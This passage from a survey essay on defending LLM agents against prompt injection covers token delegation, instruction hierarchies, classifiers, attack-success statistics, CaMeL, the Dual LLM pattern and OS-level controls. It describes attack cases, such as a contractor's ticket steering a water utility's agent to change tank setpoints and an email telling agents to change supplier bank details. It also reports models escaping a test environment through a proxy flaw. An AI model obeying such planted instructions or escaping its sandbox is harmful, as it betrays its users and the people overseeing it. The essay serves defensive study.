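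*AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes a similar system in which each agent signs the rights it passes on. Before each use of a token, the system checks every step back to the original grant, including whether anyone has withdrawn the rights. Withdrawing an earlier agent's rights therefore also disables the tokens derived from them.

Recording who passed the request to whom doesn't by itself limit what each agent can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's token exchange can list each program that acted for a user, but doesn't calculate a smaller set of permissions at each step. Surapani and colleagues find a similar gap in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. Bedrock checks permissions on every call, but when one agent calls another, it uses the permissions of its own role rather than a narrowed share of the user's authority.

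A signature has the same limitation, as an experiment in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) showed. One agent in the pipeline researched a task, a second reviewed it, and a third carried it out on a database of emails. The researchers replaced the reviewer with a compromised version that forged approvals, and ran 24 unsafe tasks three times each. Without further checks, the third agent carried out every one. When it also needed a signed approval and permission from a separate policy, it carried out none, even though the reviewer was still compromised.

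The researchers then gave the attacker the signing key and tested the signature check and the policy check separately. Only the policy check blocked unsafe actions, and it blocked all of them. They had derived this policy from the same labels they used to score the tasks, so they repeated the main test with a hand-written list of permitted actions and again saw no unsafe actions. This is good evidence that a fixed policy can contain a compromised reviewer, but a real organization would find it harder to write a correct policy than the researchers did for 60 test tasks.

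*Delegation Without Trust* measured how much a compromised sub-agent could reach in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. It could reach all of them with a shared token, but only 1.5 on average with narrowed tokens, across 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. These numbers follow almost directly from the set-up, because a narrowed token covers only the assigned task. The timing result is more informative, because it suggests that speed is a poor reason to leave the checks out. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, far less than a model takes to produce a tool call.

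The harder problem is choosing the first set of permissions. *CAPMAS* acknowledges that macaroons can't determine which rights a request needs. A program can enforce "read only", but someone first has to work out that "summarize my invoices" means "read only". *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose the permissions, with cryptography preventing later agents from expanding them. Letting a model choose conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's rule against policies that come from a model. For a routine job, an administrator can write the permissions in advance. For a request as open as "deal with the open tickets", the administrator must either grant broad permissions or let something interpret the request. Using a model for this is safer if it sees only the engineer's request and not the tickets, which is one reason to keep untrusted content away from planning,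 but the model could still misinterpret the request.

Where the check takes place also matters. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email salary information to an outsider. A check inside the agent's software can block the email because the task involved only reading the calendar, even if nothing identifies the invitation as an attack. But it doesn't stop a sub-agent that reaches the email service by another route. A check at the email service would cover both routes, but it has only a valid token and an outside address to go on, so it must allow or refuse all such emails. Surapani and colleagues recommend both checks, along with others in between.

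### The contractor's request under different rights

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant that shows how much the choice of rights matters. When a logged-in patient asked a question, the model could call a tool that retrieved medical records by patient number. The tool had the application's right to read everyone's records, so a patient could get another patient's records by asking for them. Quarkslab then instructed the model to retrieve only the logged-in patient's records. This stopped the direct request, but a request hidden in a file still worked. The hidden request failed once Quarkslab changed the tool to check that the requested number matched the logged-in patient's. The assistant used a small model from 2024, but this last fix would work with any model because the check happens in the tool.

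The same change would protect the utility if the contractor opened a chat with its agent and asked it to raise the level at station B. Under the shared service account, the control system would raise the level and log only that account. If the harness instead sent a token that identified the contractor, the control system would reject the request and could record his name, even if he had completely convinced the model.

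If the contractor files a ticket instead, the logged-in user is the engineer, and the results are different:

| Source of the command | Shared service account | Logged-in user's rights | Logged-in user's rights, limited to station B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor asks in the chat for a change at B | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Contractor's ticket leads to a change at A | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
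| Contractor's ticket leads to a change at B | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

In the last row, the engineer is allowed to make the change and the task concerns station B. So only a limit on tank levels could stop the command, and only if the value were extreme. SC Media's *After the identity fix* points out that valid credentials don't show that anyone asked for the action.

The utility could stop this attack too by applying the rule David C endorses, which reduces an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote what it reads. The ticket system already records who filed each ticket, so the harness could open a separate session for the contractor's ticket, with a token limited to the contractor's rights. The agent could still draft a recommendation in that session, but the engineer would have to check the tank and make the change personally, even if the request was legitimate.

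## Training and filtering models to ignore injected instructions

Limiting the agent to the contractor's rights protects station B because the agent can then no longer change the setpoint. A less drastic approach leaves the agent's privileges in place and tries to make the model less likely to follow the contractor's instructions. Developers can train the model to rank instructions by their source, mark untrusted text in the prompt, or screen that text with a separate classifier. David C doubts that training can ever be enough, so in practice these methods should be judged by how much they lower the odds of a successful attack.

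### Ranking instructions by source

An instruction hierarchy ranks the text a model receives by its source. The developer's standing instructions come first, the user's requests second, and text from tools last. The model should not treat text from tools as orders. If two instructions conflict, it should follow the higher-ranked one.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed training models this way. The researchers generated examples in which a lower-ranked text either fitted the higher-ranked instructions or conflicted with them. They trained the model to follow the text if it fitted, and otherwise to respond as if the text weren't there. This changes the model itself, so anyone who builds an agent on it benefits without adding software.

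Companies now use automated attackers to produce much of this training material. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios containing planted instructions aimed at sensitive information. Gemini learned to ignore those instructions and carry out the user's original request, with no significant loss on normal tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

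A ranking doesn't determine how the water utility's agent should use a ticket without obeying it. The agent could follow an instruction injected into the ticket, or it could mistake legitimate content for an injection. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, by 鲍 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI found its models sometimes mistook obstacles in a test for prompt injections. An agent that made the same mistake at the utility could ignore a real fault.

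### Marking untrusted text

Marking changes only the prompt. The harness puts delimiters around the ticket or alters its text throughout in a recognizable way, and the developer adds an instruction to treat marked text as information. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described several versions in 2024 and named the technique "spotlighting". It takes little code and works with a model somebody else trained.

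However, the model has to give the mark enough weight, and Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that writing style can outweigh a label. In Pandey and Bhujang's test on security logs, marking still helped a small, older model classify entries.

Google uses a related technique in Gemini called "security thought reinforcement", which surrounds the content with reminders to keep to the user's task. Google combines it with classifiers, the removal of suspicious links, and requests for the user's confirmation.

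### Screening text with a classifier

A classifier is a separate model that estimates how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. If the estimate is above a threshold, the harness can remove the text or stop the task. A security team can update the classifier when a new attack appears, without retraining the agent's model.

The threshold is hard to choose because attacks are usually rare. Suppose the utility screens 100,000 tickets, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious tickets and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 95 attacks and 999 honest tickets. Either someone has to check all of these roughly 1,100 tickets, more than 90% of which are false alarms, or the agent will miss nearly a thousand genuine reports. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

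Classifiers are also weak against text that doesn't look like an attack, such as the false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted in telemetry.

If a classifier misses 10% of attacks and a model trained to ignore injected instructions would still follow 2% on its own, using both lets only 0.2% succeed, provided their failures are independent. But a planted instruction that reads like routine business may well get past both, and an attacker who can test his text will look for wording that does.

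### How robust current models are

The best recent models resist most planted instructions in their developers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives two measurements, one using GPT-Red and the other using attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions. Digital Applied (2026) summarizes the equivalent report for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. SecurityWeek reported results for two older Gemini models from Google. Mellafe Zuvic, who audited the agent frameworks, compared 27 models from different developers.

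| Source and setting | What counts as a successful attack | Attempts | Type of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal test | Planted text redirects the agent beyond the user's request | Average per query | Written by an automated attacker | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| OpenAI, Gray Swan test | The agent takes a harmful action, such as stealing or destroying data | Up to 15 per scenario | Fixed set of 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
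| Digital Applied, coding | The planted attack works on a coding agent | 200 per scenario | Adaptive | Claude Fable 5: 0.41%; Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% |
| SecurityWeek, email | The attacker obtains private information | Repeated until one works | Adaptive | Gemini 2.0: 99.8%; Gemini 2.5: 53.6% |
| Mellafe Zuvic, 27 models | The model attempts an unauthorized action in a sandbox | Average per trial | Fixed | 15 flagships: 18.9%; 12 cheaper models: 60.3% |

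The Gemini results follow the definition of success in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. Google tests each planted text on many conversations that the attacker hasn't seen, so the text has to extract private information whatever the user was discussing, which is harder than making a model misbehave in some way.

In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. In another test, OpenAI gave agents access to a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private data or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none, although OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour.

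Cheaper models are more exposed to injected instructions. On OpenAI's indirect-injection test, attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time against GPT-6 Sol and 4.20% against GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, according to 鲍. Luna's rate is 20 times Astra's and slightly above the 3.77% from which Astra improved. Mellafe Zuvic found the same pattern, with cheaper models attempting the unauthorized action about three times as often as flagships, though results varied widely within each group and the comparison gives no confidence interval for the group averages. A company that runs an agent on thousands of tickets a day has a reason to choose a cheaper model, so it shouldn't assume that a flagship's result applies.

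Newer models are already replacing these. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* both date from November 2026.

### Why the figures are not comparable

The table is not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because even OpenAI's own two tests give Astra different rates, 0.21% and 8.5%. Part of the difference is that the higher figure allows 15 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, still nearly three times the internal figure of 0.21%. The two tests also used different attacks.

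The success rate of attacks can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per target. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a Gray Swan competition in which people attacked 50 agents and produced 60,000 violations of the agents' rules. Attackers produced one violation for every 25 conversations, a rate of 4%, but they got every agent to break its rules at least once, so the success rate per agent was 100%.

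The figure for Claude Fable 5 has the same problem. If attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in only 0.41% of scenarios, the model was extremely hard to attack. But if 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Comparing the figure with another company's requires knowing which of these rates it measures.

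The wording of the attack matters just as much. Mellafe Zuvic tested some models with both a crude demand for a dangerous action and a version that presented the same action as part of the user's task. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, attempted the action in none of the crude trials and 57% of the others. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 3% to 46%. A company that tested either model only on crude injections would have thought it safe. These rates count attempted actions, though, and a gate such as ScopeGate could have blocked many of them.

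Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The table lists a 2.09% attack success rate for the later Opus 4.8 in coding, compared with zero for Opus 4.6. The model may have become easier to attack, or the test may have become harder.

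Gray Swan's benchmark allows a somewhat fairer comparison because it covers models from several companies. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result on it so far. Even this ranking depends on the version of the benchmark and on whether the company's other safeguards were on. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) tests 14 models with adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time, which makes it easier to tell whether a difference comes from the model or the test.

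### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* showed in 2025 that defences that did well on fixed tests often failed against attackers who adapted to them. Google DeepMind had similar results with Gemini. The simpler defences it tried worked well against basic attacks but less well against adaptive ones, according to SecurityBrief UK.

Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models all score too well for the results to tell them apart. A model can score well on such tests and still have serious weaknesses elsewhere.

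Human attackers were still finding those weaknesses in 2026. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes to organize a competition to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. Their paper, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model.

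The competition is good evidence that no model in it was immune, but the number of models broken doesn't show how difficult each one was to break. The models faced an average of about 21,000 attempts each, so even a model that failed only once in 2,000 attempts would be expected to fail about ten times.

### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

When $n$ independent attempts each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

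$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the chance grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

For small values of $p$, the attacker needs roughly $0.69/p$ attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. At the rates in OpenAI's internal test, that was about 18 attempts before the training and 330 after it. Even 330 attempts is not many for an attacker who can automate them.

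Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate an attacker's chance of success over many attempts. Attacks on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface had a 17.8% success rate per attempt, which would make success virtually certain within 200 independent attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, if attacks always succeeded in a fifth of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would be 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 200.

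The mathematics is the same in less extreme cases. If $p$ varies between scenarios and attempts within each scenario are independent, then

$$1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-p)^n\bigr] \;\le\; 1-\bigl(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\bigr)^n ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenarios. Putting an average success rate into the simple formula therefore overstates how many scenarios will fall. This is not much comfort to the utility, which doesn't know whether its own set-up is one of the easy ones.

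Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. If he learns from each failure, his later attempts are more likely to succeed than his first, and the simple formula understates the risk.

### Detection and rate limits

An operator can often limit $n$, though it can't choose $p$ very precisely. Suppose the contractor can file ten tickets a month, and each has a 0.5% chance of success. His chance of at least one success in a year is about 45%, and he would need more than eight years to make 1,000 attempts. A limit is much less useful when anyone can open a new account and start again.

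Detection can help even more. Suppose that after each failed attempt the utility has a probability $d$ of noticing and shutting the attacker out. His chance of ever succeeding, however patient he is, is

$$\frac{p}{p+d-pd} .$$

If $p$ is 0.5% and the utility notices 5% of failures, a persistent attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being noticed. If the utility notices only 0.5%, the chance is about 50%. So a monitor that misses 19 failures out of 20 can still stop most persistent attackers, provided that somebody acts on its alerts and the attacker can't come back under another name.

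An attacker can get around both limits by practising elsewhere. If he has access to the same model, he can refine an attack on his own copy of the agent, where the utility can't see the failures. Khan's legitimate research on Cline worked this way. Zou reports that 15–50% of attacks that work on one model also work on another, so access to a different model can help too. If the attacker prepared five such attacks and their results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 56–97%, and the utility would see at most five suspicious tickets.

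### What these methods are good for

The repeated-attempts calculation applies to an attacker who picks one target and keeps trying. Many attackers don't do this. Some, for example, leave an instruction on a public web page for any system that reads it. If an attacker tries only once per target, lowering the success rate from 3.77% to 0.21% prevents about 94% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

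Lower success rates also mean that serious attacks take more effort. Google argues that its layered defences force attackers to use methods that are easier to identify or require more resources. This seems right even though the defences can fail, because a contractor with a grudge has much less time and skill than a professional red team.

Training also helps with tasks that developers can't predict in detail, such as "deal with the open tickets". Rules that keep untrusted text away from decisions work less well for these tasks. A trained model can read an unusual ticket, use the useful part and ignore an order to do something unrelated, even if nobody has written a rule for that kind of ticket. This matters for organizations with no security team.

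However, if the utility responds to better test results by letting its agent control 20 stations instead of three, each successful attack can do more damage, and the total risk may not fall. An attack success rate of 0.21% may be acceptable for an agent that drafts work orders, but not for one that can empty a town's water tank.

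## Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

Where even a 0.21% attack success rate is too high, the protection has to hold even after an attacker has fooled the model. The simplest rule of this kind, which David C endorses, is that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule came out of a discussion on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection. David C applies it to email, arguing that a model that reads email from random outsiders shouldn't have access to privileged tools, because nobody would give those outsiders access.

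### The low-water mark

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) identifies this as a "low watermark" policy, an idea from Biba's 1977 work on protecting data from corruption. In Biba's model, every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, which is higher the more people can rely on it. Lecture slides from Purdue University say that after a program $s$ reads some data $o$, its level falls to

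$$\min\bigl(i(s),\, i(o)\bigr).$$

Under the low-water-mark policy, the program may then change only things at or below its new level.

Suppose the water utility puts the contractor's ticket at level 1 and the setpoint at level 2, and its agent starts at level 2. When the agent reads the ticket, it drops to level 1, where it can draft a recommendation but not change the setpoint. Handing the job to another agent doesn't help, because an agent that reads the draft also drops to level 1.

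An agent's level can only go down, which makes the policy awkward in practice. The only remedy is to start again with an agent that hasn't read the ticket.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved how far a drop of this kind protects against leaks. The proof covers agents for which a trusted component fixes the plan before any untrusted text comes in. It compares such an agent with a hypothetical agent that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys the text it reads. The real agent counts as secure if attackers can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the hypothetical one.

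Dongol shows that an agent passes this test if the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read. The result holds whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction, and a computer has checked the proof. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees the messages he receives but not their timing.

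If the agent reads an attacker's email, then a secret, and only then loses its tools, it can send the secret before the tools are withdrawn. Withdrawing the tools after it reads the email but before it reads the secret protects that secret, but the agent may already have sent other private data from its memory.

The theorem doesn't cover a false setpoint, because a false setpoint leaks nothing, although an agent that has lost access to the tool can't change the setpoint. Dongol also points out that a monitor that refused every call would pass the test. Any design of this kind therefore also needs a measure of how much work the agent still gets done.

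### One model to read, another to act

If an agent loses its privileges when it reads untrusted text, another model can do the reading. Willison (2023) proposed a two-model design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, sits between the privileged model and the quarantined model. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the real text to the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and reports only that the summary exists. Finally, the privileged model, which never sees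 the email's text, asks the controller to display `$VAR2`.

Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on, since a category name can't contain an instruction.

Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. He learned two years later that it also had a flaw. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model never sees the notes, so nothing in them can make it call a different tool. But the quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker.

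### CaMeL

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich found that flaw and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model writes a complete program before anyone has read any untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. (CaMeL's developers call the tags on its values "capabilities", but they are not capabilities in Hardy's sense.)

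At the water utility, "deal with the open tickets" is too vague for this, because the privileged model would have to write the program without knowing what the tickets contain. Suppose the engineer asks instead for a summary of the open ticket and the pump log at station B, and for the tank level that the ticket requests. The program might be:

```
ticket = get_open_ticket(station="B")
log    = get_pump_log(station="B")
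report = reader("Summarize the fault", ticket, log)
level  = reader("Which tank level does it request?", ticket, answer=Number)
send_message(to=duty_engineer, text=report)
set_level(station="B", metres=level)
```

Here `reader` is the quarantined model. As the program runs, the interpreter gives each value a label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) writes CaMeL's labels as a pair $(S, R)$, where $S$ is the set of sources that influenced the value and $R$ is the set of those who may read it. When the program combines two values, the result has the sources of both and only the readers they share:

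$$(S_1, R_1) \sqcup (S_2, R_2) = (S_1 \cup S_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

Leaving out the engineer, whose request is behind everything, the labels in this program are:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `ticket` | Contractor | Utility staff, contractor |
| `log` | Station B's pumps | Utility staff |
| `report` | Contractor, station B's pumps | Utility staff |
| `level` | Contractor | Utility staff, contractor |

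The utility has written two policies. A message may go out only if its recipient may read the text, and a setpoint may change only if every source of the new number has the right to change that setpoint. The interpreter allows `send_message` because the duty engineer is on the staff. It blocks `set_level` because the number came from the contractor. It can then show the engineer the number and its source, and ask for approval.

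If the ticket also contains a hidden instruction to raise the level at station A, the instruction has no effect on that station. The privileged model never reads the ticket, the program contains no call for station A, and the quarantined model can return only a number for the level.

CaMeL guarantees that text arriving after the privileged model has written the program cannot add a call to it, and that no call runs if the labels on its arguments violate the policy. It doesn't guarantee that a value is true or that the policy is right. Its developers say that it does not fully solve prompt injection and that users have to write and maintain the policies.

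A request for approval should name the exact value being approved. Dongol describes an agent whose user approves the next outgoing message without specifying its contents. An injected call then uses that approval to send private data, and the system blocks the reply the user had actually approved.

### How much work CaMeL still gets done

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated everyday tasks, such as paying bills, in which the data an agent retrieves can contain an attacker's instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. SecureClaw's own system, which keeps the ordinary loop of tool calls, completed 59 of those tasks, but a small share of attacks on it succeeded.

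*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on ORBIT, the paper's own benchmark of tasks that use real shell commands. GPT-5.1 completed 98.4% of tasks without protection and 77.0% with CaMeL.

Some tasks go unfinished because of how the programs are written. The privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, had to add these formats to every tool description to get reasonable results, which it treats as a modest, one-time job. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping. These runs used MiniMax-M2.7 without any tuning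 for CaMeL, so a model that writes better programs might finish more of the tasks.

Despite the guarantee, CaMeL only reduced the attack success rate in the ORBIT results from 97.3% to 45.2%. Fifteen of the 126 attacks were in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but they can't account for most of the successes. Shell commands probably explain some of the rest. A policy for `set_level` is easy to write because the tool does one thing, whereas a single shell command can read files, start other programs and contact a server, and a check on the command's text may miss all of that.

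### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They describe six restricted designs meant to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Tasks it still permits |
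|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may only choose from a fixed list of actions, and never sees their results | Sending a customer to the right settings page |
| Plan then execute | Tool results may not add steps to the plan or change them | Emailing today's calendar to a named person |
| Map-reduce | The model that reads each document has no harmful tools and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Finding this month's invoices among many files and sending them to the accountants |
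| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not see untrusted text | Finding an address in a message and using it without reading it |
| Code then execute | Untrusted text may not change the program after the model has written it | Longer jobs with steps that the model can write down in advance |
| Context minimization | The user's prompt may not remain in the context when the model writes its answer | Looking up a price for a customer who may be trying to talk the model into a discount |

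CaMeL is an example of "code then execute". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little usefulness by following a plan fixed in advance, because strangers' emails should rarely decide which actions it takes. They are less optimistic about an assistant that organizes files, since its next command often depends on what the last one found. A fixed plan can also be dangerous even when the tools it uses look harmless. If the plan allows the assistant to search for files and move them, an injected instruction could still make it find private files and move them to a public drive.

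Map-reduce would suit the utility's vague request better than a fixed program. A separate model could read each ticket and sort it into "pump fault", "leak", "level change" or "other". The agent with the setpoint tool would see only the station and the category, then look up the utility's own procedure for that category. Someone who wrote a dishonest ticket could get it put in the wrong category, but couldn't supply a number or affect how the agent handled any other ticket. The agent would also miss any useful detail the contractor had written.

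### The rule of two

Choosing among these patterns takes some expertise. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The utility's agent reads the contractor's tickets, has access to the control system and changes setpoints. An agent that needs all three abilities should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The utility could limit its agent to tickets from its own staff, run it on a test copy of the controls, or let it only draft changes for the engineer.

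Meta allows an agent to change capabilities during a session. For example, it might browse the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta also warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance because a user approves a warning without reading it.

The rule is easy to misapply to a team of agents. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built five agents that pay a small firm's suppliers. Only one read email from outside, and it could neither see private data nor pay anyone. Each agent therefore followed the rule when considered alone. But the agents passed text to one another, so a supplier's words could reach the other four, all of which could access private data and make changes.

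Alhindi tested this with an email that told AI assistants to change a supplier's bank details. In 40 runs, the instruction reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the agent changed the details in seven of those runs. No payment went to the attacker, because the team had already approved each invoice with the old account. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a small parser that used no model and extracted only four fields, such as the invoice number and the total. In another 40 runs, the instruction never reached any agent.

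This form of separation takes the least work when it is available. The utility could use it if its ticket form had fields for the station and the type of fault, and the agent never received the text from the comments box.

### Keeping the ordinary loop

A program written in advance can't react to surprises. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes ELBA, a 2026 system that enforces the privilege-drop rule directly while letting an agent alternate between reading and acting. The main agent sends a sub-agent to read untrusted text. The sub-agent's privileges drop to those of the text's source, while the main agent keeps its own. The sub-agent returns its answer in a sealed form that the main agent can pass to a tool without opening. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the sub-agent may still use any tool that its reduced privileges allow.

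ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack as CaMeL did when both systems enforced their policies. All four models in the comparison resisted every standard attack even without the policies, so the test couldn't show whether the policies worked. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by replacing the sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's. Between 16% and 42% of these forced attacks succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, and none of the 2,940 succeeded with them. However, the policies sharply reduced task completion under attack, from 67–76% to 40–48%.

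### Checks in the operating system

For an agent that runs shell commands, the check can move down into the operating system, which has to carry out every file access and network request whatever the command looked like. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, built a shell that works this way:

1. The command starts with the label of everything in the agent's context.
2. A monitor in the operating system notes each file that the command opens, and a proxy notes each server that it contacts. The command's label takes on theirs, by the same kind of combination that CaMeL uses.
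3. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command ends, the shell compares its label with the policy, then saves the changes or asks the user to approve them.
4. Nobody can take back a network request, so the proxy checks each one before sending it. Even a request to read a page counts, because its address can contain private data.

Kim and colleagues ran the shell with GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, on 17 office tasks and 19 attacks, three times each. They also assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model produced as soon as planted text reached it. With nobody available to approve exceptions, all 51 attack runs succeeded without protection and none of 40 succeeded with it. Task completion fell from 94.1% to 58.8% with protection.

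The losses were concentrated in tasks that combined untrusted data with confidential information, which is close to the combination that Meta's rule addresses. The agent completed only six of the 27 runs of this kind. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that combined untrusted data with public information.

An ideal approver, who refused every call the attack had influenced and allowed all others, recovered most of this work, raising completion to 88.2% with an average of 1.2 requests per completed task. Asking about everything an unprotected shell couldn't guarantee took 6.7 requests. In 39 of 45 attack runs, the first request the approver saw was the attack itself. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that people approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Fewer requests might make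 people read more closely, but nobody has tested that with this shell. Runs also took 17–34% longer.

Any such check is only as sound as the software that enforces it. Alhindi recounts that OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the proxy that was the environment's only route out. Alhindi's system therefore uses seL4, a very small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its security. Each agent and each tool runs in a separate compartment, and an agent can call a tool only if it holds a capability, in Hardy's sense, for that tool.

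On AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, this reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 7%. Without an attack, task completion fell from 68% to 58%, though the difference could be chance. When a script took over the agent completely, the kernel stopped 181 of 248 attacks. The rest used only tools that the task required, such as a payment tool with the attacker as the recipient. seL4 doesn't track where a recipient's name came from, so stopping those attacks would require labels. The results are a best case, because Alhindi gave each agent exactly the tools in the benchmark's model answer, and the prototype ran in an emulator that seL4's proofs don't cover.

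Two other systems give up the guarantee in return for lower overhead. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces written policies in the operating system and explains each refusal so the agent can try something else. It prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour in 361 tasks and made runs 1.9–8.4% slower. Kashyap and colleagues' system works out what the user's request permits, compares it with what the agent's processes do, and asks a small language model to judge unclear cases. The table includes its averages across four models.

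| Design | Attacks that succeeded, without and with protection | Tasks completed, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, tested by Kashyap and colleagues | 97% → 45% | 98% → 77% |
| ELBA, in *Language-Based Agent Control* | 16–42% → 0% | 67–76% → 40–48% |
| Labelled shell, Kim and colleagues | 100% → 0% | 94% → 59% |
| seL4, Alhindi | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% |
| System monitor, Kashyap and colleagues | 55% → 26% | 98% → 98% |

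The tests used different models, tasks and attacks, so we can't use the table to rank the designs. It does show how much task completion has fallen so far in systems that offer a guarantee. The two systems that stopped every attack were tested against an attacker who already controlled the model, and their task completion rates fell by between 23 and 35 percentage points. The system monitor barely reduced task completion, but it let through nearly half of the attacks that had worked without it.

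The labelled shell also helps the utility by storing each label with its file. If a false note from the contractor's ticket enters the agent's memory, the note keeps the ticket's label. If the agent runs a script a month later that reads the note, the script becomes untrusted too. If the utility's policy accepts setpoint commands only from trusted scripts, the proxy holds the script's command until the engineer approves it.

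## What privilege separation leaves unprotected

The engineer's approval matters because the other safeguards only limit which actions the agent can take. Software that compares a command with a rule cannot determine whether the command serves its purpose. If $P$ is the set of permitted actions and $H(a, s)$ is the harm that action $a$ does when the system is in state $s$, an attacker who controls the agent can do as much harm as

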